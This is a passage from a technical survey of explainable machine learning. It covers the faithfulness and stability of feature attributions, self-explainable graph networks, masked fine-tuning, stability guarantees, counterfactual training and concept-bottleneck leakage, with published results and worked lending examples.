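Researchers have tested this idea most thoroughly on graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A self-explainable graph network highlights part of the graph as the basis for its prediction. Some designs pass only that part to the predictor. Less strict designs give each edge an importance weight or compare pieces of the graph with prototypes learned from the training data.

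In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested four of these looser networks on two collections of molecules and two artificial datasets. They ran both kinds of removal test, keeping only the highlighted part or deleting it, and repeated every measurement with a random part of the same size. The random part did at least as well as the highlighted part in 15 of the 42 reported comparisons.

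The worst case was a network that classified an artificial dataset perfectly. Each graph contains either a house shape or a ring of five nodes, and that shape alone determines the label. Removing the part of the graph given as the explanation changed whether the network's answer was right in only 1% of cases, whereas removing a random part did so in 50%. The explanation therefore left out most of what the network relied on.

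Some of the scores would have looked excellent without the random baseline. One network had an unfaithfulness score of 0.00, the best possible, on molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, but random parts of the same molecules also scored 0.00. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that the explanations may be faithful at a different level. A network that compares a graph with prototypes does use the similarities it reports, but there is no exact way to translate a similarity into a list of nodes.

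Even an accurate selection can omit causes. According to *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), explanations that contain only the smallest part of the input sufficient for the label can be completely unfaithful on some tasks, because a faithful explanation has to include everything that could have caused the prediction. For the restaurant review, an explanation that named only "cold" would leave out the other words that could have caused the prediction.

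### How a selection can encode the answer

Passing only the selected part of the input to the predictor does not solve the problem if the developer trains the selector and predictor together. For example, the selector could classify a film review using the whole text, then select a full stop if the review is positive or a comma if it is negative. The predictor could learn to classify reviews from these punctuation marks with perfect accuracy. The explanation would correctly show that the predictor used only the punctuation, but it would not show how the selector classified the review.

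Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) show in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* that ordinary training can produce codes like this. Their simplest example is a graph with red and blue nodes, whose label depends on which colour is more common. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which carry no information. The selector can count the red and blue nodes, then select the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue, and the violet node otherwise. Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published designs can reach the lowest possible error in this way whenever every graph contains such a set of irrelevant nodes, one for each label. Green and violet could also swap meanings, so two equally accurate networks could give opposite explanations of the same graph.

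The proof shows only that these solutions exist, not that training will find them. Azzolin and colleagues therefore trained three designs with their usual losses and examined the explanations. The table gives some of their results for handwritten digits and film reviews converted to graphs. "Rejected" is the share of explanations that failed a new faithfulness test described below.

| Network | Data | Accuracy | Rejected | What the explanations highlighted |
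|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | Digits | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit |
| SMGNN | Digits | 86.8% | 99.5% | The background |
| GSAT | Reviews | 84.0% | 0% | The whole review |
| SMGNN | Reviews | 83.0% | 4.3% | Emotional words |
| DIR | Reviews | 82.5% | 49.5% | Punctuation and common words such as "the" |

The same design, SMGNN, gave sensible explanations of reviews and useless explanations of digits, and nobody could have detected the problem from its accuracy. The test conditions did favour short explanations, because Azzolin and colleagues adjusted the training to encourage them and let DIR select only 10% of each review instead of the original 60%. They also added a comma and a full stop to every review as separate nodes, which made a code easier to form. Still, many developers would want short explanations because they are easier to understand, and a code is the shortest kind. DIR lost only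 about two percentage points of accuracy when its selections shrank, partly because it could encode the answer in punctuation.

Common removal tests can miss these codes. For example, suppose a graph has more red nodes than blue, and its explanation is the green node. If an auditor deletes everything except the green node, no red or blue nodes remain, which counts as a tie. The selector picks green again and the prediction stays the same, so the explanation appears sufficient.

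Azzolin and colleagues' Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) keeps the explanation but repeatedly removes different parts of the rest of the graph, running the whole network again each time. Deleting only the red nodes leaves a blue majority, so the selector switches to violet and the prediction changes. EST rejects an explanation if the prediction changes in any trial, and Azzolin and colleagues allowed 50 trials per graph. When they trained networks to give false explanations, EST rejected between 48% and 100% of those explanations, depending on the network and dataset. In one of these cases, an older test rejected none.

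EST may reject a true explanation because a partly deleted graph is out-of-distribution. It also cannot detect an explanation that includes too much, so GSAT passed the test on the reviews by highlighting every word.

A developer can prevent the selector and predictor from developing a code by training them separately. The developer first trains the predictor on random selections of text. Commas appear in these selections about equally often for positive and negative reviews, so the predictor learns not to associate them with either. The developer then freezes the predictor and trains the selector. Since selecting commas no longer helps, the selector has to find words that are informative in themselves.

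This repair leaves part of the decision hidden. In a review that calls the acting wonderful and the plot dreadful, the selector can pass on either adjective, and the predictor will give a confident answer based on that word alone. The explanation correctly shows which word the predictor used, but not why the selector chose it. The predictor must also handle random fragments, which is harder than judging well-chosen evidence and may reduce its accuracy.

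### Training a model so that removal tests are valid

Removal tests, too, need a predictor that can handle any fragment of a text. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, train an ordinary classifier to do this. They do not change its structure or train it to give any particular explanation. An auditor can then test any feature attribution on the resulting faithfulness-measurable model without retraining it.

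They started with RoBERTa, a language model trained to predict words hidden behind a special mask symbol. Such models are usually trained on texts with only 12% or 15% of the words masked, and they may lose the ability to handle the symbol when a developer fine-tunes them (trains them further for a particular task). A removal test, however, can mask up to 100% of a text.

The training method, masked fine-tuning, masks words in half of the texts in each batch, at a rate chosen at random between 0% and 100% for each text. It leaves the other half intact so that the model also learns to classify complete texts. The developer decides when to stop training by checking the model on both a masked and an unmasked copy of the validation data.

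The researchers tested this on 16 datasets, including film reviews, medical notes and questions about short passages. On average, accuracy on complete texts was no lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, and on some tasks it was slightly higher. Masking every training example reduced accuracy and often made training unstable. Masked fine-tuning was also unstable, but only for the larger version of RoBERTa on two artificial question-answering datasets, where up to three of five runs failed. Masked fine-tuning also needed about twice as many passes through the data.

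When every word is masked, the input contains only information about the length of the text, so a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse, which shows that the masked texts were out-of-distribution for them. Models with masked fine-tuning reached this baseline.

A second check covers partly masked texts, because an explanation does not select words at random and its masks may differ from any that the model was trained on. Madsen and colleagues used a statistical test called MaSF, which records the network's internal values on randomly masked validation texts. It then measures how unusual those values are when the masks come from an explanation, and combines thousands of such comparisons into a single probability. Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. A few datasets failed when every word was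 masked, which the researchers attribute to the small number of fully masked texts in the validation data. A test of this kind can detect unfamiliar inputs but cannot prove that there are none.

The faithfulness measurement itself then works as follows. An explanation method ranks the words of a text, and the auditor masks the top 10%. The method ranks the remaining words afresh, because a duplicate may matter more once its twin has gone, and the auditor masks another 10%. This continues until nothing is left. The auditor plots the model's accuracy at each step and compares it with the accuracy when the same number of words are masked at random. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its curve falls below the random one:

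relative score = (area between the random curve and the explanation's curve) / (area between the random curve and the accuracy with everything masked)

The denominator represents a supposedly ideal explanation, where removing the first words is enough to reduce the model to guessing. The results below are for SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews. Signed methods distinguish words that support the prediction from words that count against it, while unsigned methods give only the size of each word's effect. The last column is the average gap between the two curves.

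| Explanation method | Relative score | Average gap in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, unsigned | 40.4% | 12.2 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 45.3% | 13.7 |
| Leave-one-out, unsigned | 54.9% | 16.6 |
| Input times gradient, signed | −12.2% | −3.7 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6% | 31.8 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3% | 51.6 |
| Beam search, signed | 187.3% | 56.4 |

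A score can exceed 100% because the "ideal" explanation is not the best possible one. Suppose a positive review calls a film slow but wonderful. If both adjectives are masked, the model has to guess, and on SST2 it would be right about half the time. A signed method can mask "wonderful" and leave "slow", and the model then confidently gives the wrong answer. The table implies that accuracy averaged about 81% under random masking and about 30% under signed leave-one-out, which is far worse than guessing.

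Signed and unsigned scores are therefore not directly comparable. Most of the difference between 40.4% for gradients and 171.3% for leave-one-out comes from signs. Unsigned leave-one-out still scores higher than unsigned gradients, but only by 54.9% to 40.4%. But signs don't help if they are wrong. On SST2, signed input-times-gradient, which multiplies each gradient by its input, found important words less well than a random ranking. The same method scored 65.7% on an artificial question-answering dataset, so a method's score on one task is a poor guide to its score on another.

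Like LIME on ERASER, the leading methods have an advantage because they work much as the test does. Beam search goes furthest, since it looks for the masking order with the best faithfulness score. It builds orders word by word and keeps the best ten at each step. This is a strength if masking a word is what a user means by removing its influence, because the explanation then directly answers the user's question. But a high score does not show that the explanation would do well under another definition of faithfulness. Beam search was also too slow for the researchers to use on their datasets of long texts, because the number of runs grows with the square of the text's length.

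Madsen and colleagues believe that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful as well as easier to test. They could not check this by measuring the same explanations on a model with ordinary fine-tuning, because masked texts are out-of-distribution for that model and the measurement would be invalid. Instead, they compare their results with earlier ones from a version of Remove and Retrain that also re-ranks the words at each step. Gradients scored 26.1% in the earlier results and 40.4% with masked fine-tuning, and unsigned integrated gradients scored 32.9% and 45.3%. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is imperfect, because the models differ and retraining can leak the correct label through the pattern of masks. The argument for improved faithfulness is stronger for methods that work by masking, such as leave-one-out, because they compute their scores from masked texts,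 which are out-of-distribution after ordinary fine-tuning.

The method was designed for classifiers built on models like RoBERTa, which already have a mask symbol. Models that write text from left to right usually don't, and Madsen and colleagues expected that adding one would be harder, though Steerling-8B has since used masked training at the scale of pretraining. A bank with a suitable classifier would only need to fine-tune it differently, but it would have to do so before using the model on applicants.

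## Stability measured, trained for and guaranteed

The reasons a bank gives an applicant for its decision can change when very little else has. Her income may have risen by a few dollars, the explanation software may have drawn different random samples, or the bank may have retrained its network. Researchers use the word "stability" in all three cases but measure it differently in each, and not every change in the reasons is a fault.

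### Small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's ratio divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that this assumes the model treats similar inputs similarly. In one of their examples, a small network gives a point and its close neighbours the same label, but its internal activity for some of those neighbours resembles its activity for the other class. They argue that the explanation for those neighbours should differ from the explanation for the point.

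They therefore compare the explanation with the model. Relative output stability is the largest value of

‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

over nearby inputs x′ that get the same label, where e(x) is the list of attribution scores and h(x) is the model's raw output. Dividing each change by the original attribution turns it into a proportion, so a method no longer looks unstable just because it uses large numbers. The drawback is that tiny scores can dominate the result. A factor whose score moves from 0.001 to 0.01 has changed by 900%, though no bank would mention it in a letter. Another version divides by the change in the network's internal activity instead of its output.

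Relative output stability can penalize a correct explanation because it compares changes in the explanation only with changes in the output. For example, the lender's score is the smaller of an income rating and a repayment rating. An applicant with 2.0 for income and 2.1 for repayment scores 2.0 because of her income, while one with 2.1 and 2.0 gets the same score because of her repayment history. A correct explanation has to switch factors although the output stays the same, so it rates very poorly on this measure. The version that uses changes in the network's internal activity could avoid this, but the auditor needs access to the network's internals.

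Agarwal and colleagues tested seven explanation methods on records of borrowers, defendants and earners, and none was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for several noisy copies of the input, did best on the measures that account for the model's behaviour.

### Repeated runs

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) uses two numbers to measure how much LIME's explanations vary because of its random sampling. The first shows whether repeated runs select the same variables, and the second shows whether each variable gets a similar coefficient every time. A bank's explanations could score well on the first and badly on the second if the same four factors always appeared but their weights varied widely between runs.

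Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask how far down a ranked list the order can be trusted. They run a method 50 times on one input and estimate the distribution of each feature's score. The separation between two features is then

d = 1 − (area under both curves) / (area under either curve)

Suppose debt's score averages 0.30 and length of residence's averages 0.26, and each varies between runs along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. The separation between the two curves is about 0.81, and it falls to about 0.55 if both standard deviations double. The auditor chooses a threshold for separation, and the method's k-stability is the number of features at the top of the list that stay separated by at least that much.

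For one kind of model on four datasets, SHAP's k-stability was at least as high as LIME's in 74% to 100% of cases. On two of these datasets, SHAP gave nearly the same scores in every run. DiCE, which looks for altered inputs that would change the prediction, did no better than random scores in 82% of cases on one dataset.

Conti and colleagues prove that a method reaches the maximum separation if its scores converge on the true importances and those importances all differ. A method that converges on false importances also reaches the maximum if they all differ. A correct method can do badly when two factors matter equally, because it cannot separate them.

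Taking more samples reduces this kind of instability, but fixing the random seed only hides it. The bank would get the same list each time, though a different seed would still produce a different list. *OptiLIME* (2020) tunes LIME to be as stable as possible while its linear model still fits the original model well near the input.

### Why a stable explanation can be wrong

An explanation that never changes is perfectly stable but uninformative, and some real methods have a milder form of this problem. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) added slight noise to photographs and correlated the explanations before and after. The correlation was 0.32 for gradient saliency and 0.78 for guided backpropagation. But guided backpropagation's maps also hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers,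 so some of its stability probably comes from depending so little on the network.

Instability can be stronger evidence about an explanation's faithfulness than stability. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) considers the worst error an explanation can make in predicting how the model responds to changes near an input. This error cannot be small if the explanation varies much more than the model does. Such excess variation therefore shows that the explanation is unfaithful, but its absence does not prove that the explanation is faithful.

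*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues more optimistically that robust explanations should help uncover faithful ones and that their findings should recur across methods. That seems reasonable for methods that respond to the model, but methods that mostly trace the edges in a photograph would also agree with one another without being faithful.

Making an explanation more stable without changing the model can make it less faithful to the model. Suppose an extra $1,000 of debt lowers one applicant's score by 1 point and a nearly identical applicant's by 3. A faithful method reports 1 and 3. A perfectly stable method might report 2 for both, which is off by 1 point each time. A method that minimises the squared errors plus half the squared difference between its two reports gives 1.5 and 2.5. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) says that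 every explanation method has to manage this trade-off, and that the right balance depends on the task.

The same conflict arises with images. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trace noisy gradient maps to ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Networks built from these units have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels, so a noisy map may be accurate. Grad-CAM gives smoother maps, but in effect it explains a simpler substitute for the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure the resulting gap and try regularising the network itself. In the debt example, that would mean retraining the model until the true effects were 1.5 and 2.5, so that the smoother explanation was also correct.

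### Training a smoother model

A gradient changes quickly where the model's output curves sharply. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, measures this curvature. Dombrowski and colleagues show that if its size never exceeds H* along a path of length D between two inputs, then

‖∇g(x) − ∇g(x′)‖ ≤ H* D

where g is the score of the predicted class. A limit on curvature therefore limits how much a gradient explanation can change.

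They lower the curvature in three ways. First, they use weight decay, which penalises large weights. Second, they replace ReLU units, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 when the input crosses zero, with softplus units, whose slope rises gradually. At one setting they used, it rises from 0.27 at −0.1 to 0.73 at 0.1. Third, they add the squared size of the Hessian to the training loss. Computing it exactly would take a backward pass for every pixel, so they estimate it from random directions.

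With all three measures, the correlation between maps before and after noise rose from 0.32 to 0.73 for gradients and from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients. Moderate weight decay also improved accuracy, which reached 88% in the best networks. Strong settings of any of the three measures reduced accuracy.

Lower curvature also makes a gradient more useful as an explanation. The gradient predicts the effect of a change of size D with an error of at most H*D²/2, where H is the maximum curvature, so it stays accurate over a wider range in a smoother model. Changing the model in this way therefore improves both the stability and the faithfulness of the explanation.

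A smoother model can still produce unstable lists of reasons. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, point out that people usually see only the top few features, and whether these keep their places depends on the gaps between scores as well as on curvature. If debt barely outranks length of residence, even a slight change can reverse them. Their training method, R2ET, rewards wide gaps and penalises curvature:

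L = L_task − λ₁ (gaps between the top features and the rest) + λ₂ ‖H‖

They tested it with an attack that searches for a small change to the input that displaces the top features without changing the prediction. The table gives the percentage of top features that remained after the attack. The brain data are graphs of connections in people's brains.

| Training | Bank records | COMPAS | Digits | Brain data |
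|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 45.5 |
| Curvature penalty only | 78.4 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 58.2 |
| Gap reward only | 100.0 | 91.0 | 82.8 | 60.7 |
| R2ET (both) | 80.4 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 71.6 |

The curvature penalty helped on digits and brain data but slightly reduced stability on the two tabular datasets. Softplus units alone did best on COMPAS, at 99.5%. The tabular figures are inflated. The COMPAS data have 16 features and the test counts the top eight, so two random lists would share half their entries on average.

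Accuracy hardly fell, because Chen and colleagues considered only networks whose AUC on validation data was at most 0.02 below that of an ordinarily trained network. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The table therefore shows how much stability a developer can gain with almost no loss of accuracy.

The R2ET paper reports comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the share of top features that must be removed before the prediction flips as evidence that the method's explanations are faithful. These scores are hard to compare between separately trained networks, because a smoother network may react less to any removal. The reward for wide gaps between importance scores protects the ranking by concentrating the model's sensitivity in a few features. Unlike lower curvature, this does not make the gradient accurate over a wider range.

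### What a guarantee covers

A failed attack does not prove that no attack can succeed. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, give such a proof, but it concerns the prediction rather than the explanation. In their opening example, a network given only the quarter of an image that SHAP ranks highest still classifies it as a goldfish, but adding one more patch changes the label to axolotl. They call a selection of features stable up to radius r if adding any r or fewer of the other features leaves the label unchanged.

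To guarantee this, they replace the model with a smoothed version. It runs the original model on many randomly masked copies of the input and averages the class probabilities. Each feature is visible in a share λ of the copies, and adding a feature makes no difference to the copies that hide it. One extra feature can therefore lower the leading class's probability by at most λ and raise the runner-up's by at most λ. If these probabilities are p₁ and p₂ when the model sees only the selected features, the label is safe up to

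r = (p₁ − p₂) / 2λ

With λ = 1/4, p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 1.4, so the guarantee covers any one extra patch. Even with complete confidence, it would cover only two of the 64 patches in each image. Reducing λ to 1/8 raises that limit to four, but each copy then hides seven-eighths of the image on average.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed model, which runs the original model 64 times for each prediction in most of Xue and colleagues' experiments. Accuracy falls as λ shrinks, especially for ResNet-50. Xue and colleagues describe this drop as small, but *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that two of them co-wrote, calls the performance trade-offs severe. The guarantee is also conservative, since direct attacks that added up to half the image often failed to change the label.

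The guarantee also does not show that a similar image would get a similar explanation. An explanation that selects every feature is perfectly stable, because no features remain to add.

Jin and colleagues ask instead how often the label survives. Their stability rate is the share of all ways of adding up to r features that leave it unchanged. An auditor can estimate this for any model, without smoothing, by trying random additions. To be within ε of the true rate with probability 1 − δ, the auditor needs

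N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

trials, or 738 for an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence. If the label survives every trial, 59 are enough to conclude with the same confidence that at most 5% of additions would change it.

An explanation can have a high stability rate and still have a serious weakness. Suppose an image has 196 patches, the explanation selects 49, and one of the other 147 changes the label whenever it is added. There are 10,879 ways to add zero, one or two patches, and only 147 of them include the harmful one, so the stability rate is 98.6%. The weakness may not matter if the changes are accidental, but it does if someone can choose which patch to add.

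In experiments on images, LIME and SHAP explanations had higher stability rates than gradient-based ones. The methods were harder to tell apart on a language model. Mild smoothing, which keeps at least half the features on average, often raised the rate while largely preserving accuracy.

### When retrained models disagree

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020, *How Good is your Explanation?*) measure stability across retrained models by training five networks of similar accuracy, each on a different 80% of the data. They compare explanations of the same image from two networks, one of which did not train on that image. The explanations should be similar if both networks classify the image correctly and differ if only one does. One score, MeGe, measures the average similarity when both are correct. A second, ReCo, measures how well the distance between explanations separates the two cases,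 from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

Smoother models helped here too. Fel and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change faster than their input, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. ReCo rose from 0.15 to 0.81 for gradient saliency and from 0.15 to 0.90 for SmoothGrad, at similar accuracy, but fell from 0.49 to 0.24 for Grad-CAM++. Any two of the five networks share three-quarters of their training images, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in the data rather than from chance in training.

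These scores count disagreement between two correct networks as a defect. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, by contrast, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations should reveal when the models in a Rashomon set, a group of models that perform similarly, reach their predictions in different ways. A developer can then use the explanations to choose between the models.

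They show that common scores can conceal differences in how much each factor counts. One linear model gives two factors weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.3. Scores based only on the signs and order of the weights rate any explanation the same for both models, although the first factor counts about 2.3 times as much as the second in one model and about 1.7 times as much in the other.

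Their alternative, AXE, tests whether the features an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output from similar cases. In their tests, it detected every attempt to disguise a model's reliance on a protected attribute such as race. But AXE uses only the model's predictions on the dataset, so it cannot distinguish a model that relies on postcode from one that relies on the nearest branch if their predictions always match.

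An explanation method can give different explanations for networks that fit the same data equally well without being at fault. Suppose a bank records each applicant's stated income x₁ and verified income x₂, and the two have always been equal. Networks that compute 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ then fit the past data equally well. A correct explanation attributes the first network's output to stated income, the second's to verified income, and the third's to both. The method is at fault if its explanations differ for networks that respond identically to every possible input, as when two runs of LIME give different explanations of a single network.

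The disagreement may still reveal a problem with a model. When an applicant exaggerates her income, the first network will score her too high. The bank could have foreseen this from the explanations, but not from the past data. However, someone who takes one network's list as a fact about borrowers may wrongly conclude that verified income does not matter.

A designer can sometimes make training produce the same network every time by adding weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 4 for each of the first two networks and 2 for the third, so training would always produce the even split. This works for a linear model because it has a single best solution under this penalty, but a deep network may have many.

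Fixing the concepts in advance, as a concept bottleneck with named concepts does, keeps their names the same across retrained networks, whereas a SENN learns its own concepts and retraining can produce lists with no entries in common. But if "steady income" and "long employment" nearly always occur together, one bottleneck network can rely on the first and another on the second, just as with raw inputs. The impossibility result for correlated features applies to the weights on these concepts too. Two networks can also compute "steady income" from different entries on the form, so the name may not mean the same thing in both. Shared names make such disagreements easier to notice, but to remove them, the designer would also have to constrain how each network computes its concepts and how much weight it gives them.

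## Making explanations understandable and plausible

Suppose the bank's network lowers an applicant's score partly because she applied after midnight. A faithful explanation includes the hour, which seems absurd to her. An auditor could switch to a method that lists only her debts, which she would find more convincing, but that list would misdescribe the network. In an audit, then, plausibility is no evidence of faithfulness. A designer can retrain the network until the hour no longer affects the score, and a faithful explanation will then be plausible too.

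### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed a direct way to do this in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). Someone who knows the task marks the features that should not matter for each training example, and the loss penalises the model's gradients for those features:

L = L_task + λ Σᵢ (Aᵢ ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log pₖ)²

Aᵢ is 1 for a marked feature and 0 for any other, and pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. If the bank marks the hour, training favours a network whose predictions stay the same when the hour changes slightly.

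The penalty covers only slight changes, so the network could still treat day and night differently if its output stayed constant within each. Gradient saliency misses savings above a ceiling for the same reason. The network could also infer the hour from an unmarked entry, such as whether the applicant used a phone or a computer in a branch. The bank also has to know in advance which reasons are wrong.

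### Counterfactual training

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the outcome, such as "with $3,000 less debt, you would have got the loan". In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) call a counterfactual plausible if it resembles real members of the desired class, and actionable if the person could make the change. They measure plausibility by the distance from real data, without asking people what they find convincing.

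Their method searches for counterfactuals during training and uses them to correct the network. In simplified form, the loss is

L = L_task + λ₁ [s(x′) − s(x⁺)] + λ₂ L_adv + λ₃ L_size

where s is the network's score for the desired class, x′ is a counterfactual and x⁺ is a real example of that class. The second term lowers the score of invented profiles and raises the score of real ones. If the network would approve someone with no debt and no income, a profile that hardly any good borrower has, training makes that route to approval harder. L_adv uses unfinished counterfactuals from the search: while every feature is still close to its original value, the network should keep the original label. L_size stops the scores from becoming too large.

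People cannot act on a counterfactual that requires them to be older. To protect a feature such as age, Altmeyer and colleagues copy its value from the counterfactual into the real example, so the second term does not penalise differences in age. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, this makes a linear classifier relatively less sensitive to the protected feature.

In tests on nine datasets, this method reduced the average distance between counterfactuals and real examples by 15.6% compared with ordinary training. The table covers the four real tabular datasets. "Cost" is the total change a counterfactual requires when age is fixed, and "success" is the share of searches that reached the desired class when every feature could change.

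| Dataset | Distance from real examples | Cost | Sensitivity to age | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults | −10% | +18% | 0.20 → 0.00 | 100% → 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −66% | 0.16 → 0.71 | 100% → 94% |
| California housing | −11% | −44% | 0.05 → 0.04 | 100% → 100% |
| Adult (census) | no clear change | no clear change | 0.74 → 0.48 | 99% → 68% |

On the two credit datasets, the size of the changes required for approval and the network's sensitivity to age moved in opposite directions. The network for card defaults stopped using age, but the required changes became larger. On Give Me Some Credit, the changes became much smaller, but sensitivity to age rose. Altmeyer and colleagues measured sensitivity with integrated gradients and suggest that their choice of baseline may not have suited Give Me Some Credit. In any case, smaller required changes do not show that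 a network ignores age.

The figures for distance and cost include only successful searches, so some of the improvement on card defaults may come from leaving out the difficult cases. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that longer searches would find more counterfactuals. Accuracy on unaltered data barely changed, except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially.

### Concept bottleneck models

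Counterfactuals work for a loan form because each entry means something to the applicant, but the individual pixels of an x-ray have no such meaning. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) therefore base predictions on concepts that an expert would use. One network, g, turns the x-ray into scores for concepts such as bone spurs, and a second, f, grades the arthritis from those scores alone. Training requires concept labels as well as the correct grade for each x-ray.

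There are three ways to train the two networks. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts while f learns to predict the grade from the true concept labels. In sequential training, f learns from the scores of a finished g. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

L = L_Y + λ L_C

where L_Y is the prediction loss and L_C is the concept loss. A small λ lets training bend the concepts to improve the prediction.

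Koh and colleagues tested all three on knee x-rays, using ten concepts, and on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. The x-ray column gives the root mean square error for arthritis grades, which run from 0 to 3.

| Training | X-ray error | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

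The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on x-rays. On birds, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and 6.5 with independent training. Koh and colleagues also used linear probes to try to recover the concepts from standard networks after training. The probes got 9% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. On x-rays, a probe did no better on a self-explaining neural network, which learns its own concepts, than on a standard one.

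A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that concept, and f then recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the dataset's labels instead of a radiologist. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best because its f had learned from true values. In a joint model with λ at 0.01 instead of 1, corrections slightly increased the error because the scores no longer matched the concepts well.

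### Concept leakage

A concept score can be accurate and still contain information that the concept's name doesn't describe. Suppose an insurer's model predicts claims from a few concepts, including "plays sports" but not gender. If gender helps to predict claims, training could produce a sports score of 0.73 for men who play sports and 0.74 for women who do. Both scores count as yes, so the concept looks perfectly accurate, but the model can use the second decimal to distinguish men from women. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a model that predicts whether someone is male encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

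*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reports strong evidence of leakage from knee x-ray models trained with only one concept each. A predictor given the true value of that concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. Their single concept score must therefore have contained much more information about the knee than the concept it was named after.

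The same problem can occur without joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to recognise fours and fives, using a set of handwritten digits that contained neither. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept scores. Since neither concept was ever present, accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The scores varied with how closely each digit resembled a four or a five, and this variation carried information about the other digits, even though the first network had not been trained to help with the second task.

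### Measuring and reducing leakage

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy achievable with the true concepts. This measure detects nothing when the true concepts already allow perfect accuracy.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, instead compare how informative the predicted and true concepts are. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

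CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

Here ĉᵢ is the predicted concept, cᵢ is the true one and y is the outcome. H(y) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and I is how much knowing the concept reduces it. If knowing whether someone plays sports removes 10% of the uncertainty about claims and the model's sports score removes 25%, the leakage is 0.15. A second score measures how much the concepts reveal about one another.

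A model can have perfect concept accuracy and still have leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple shapes, and both predicted every concept and outcome correctly. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model still predicted every outcome correctly, but the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

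Leakage was usually worse when the concept loss had little weight or the concept set left out information needed for the task. It also tended to rise when f was too simple. Developers often choose a linear f because readers can follow it, but if the outcome is not a linear function of the concepts, the concept scores can end up encoding the missing part of the calculation. Making the last step easier to understand can therefore make the explanation less faithful.

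The most reliable remedy is to round each concept to yes or no and train f on the concepts' true labels. Parisini and colleagues found practically no leakage in such models. Rounding alone may not be enough, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about the input, but an f trained on true labels cannot learn to exploit such patterns. These models are less accurate when the concepts are incomplete. After Parisini and colleagues removed many of the concepts from five datasets, the accuracy achievable with the true values of the rest fell from about 100% to between 66% and 84%.

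Concept embedding models avoid this loss by giving each concept a list of numbers instead of one score. Parisini and colleagues report that the models' accuracy on birds stays about the same even with 90% of the concepts removed, which suggests that the named concepts contribute little to the predictions.

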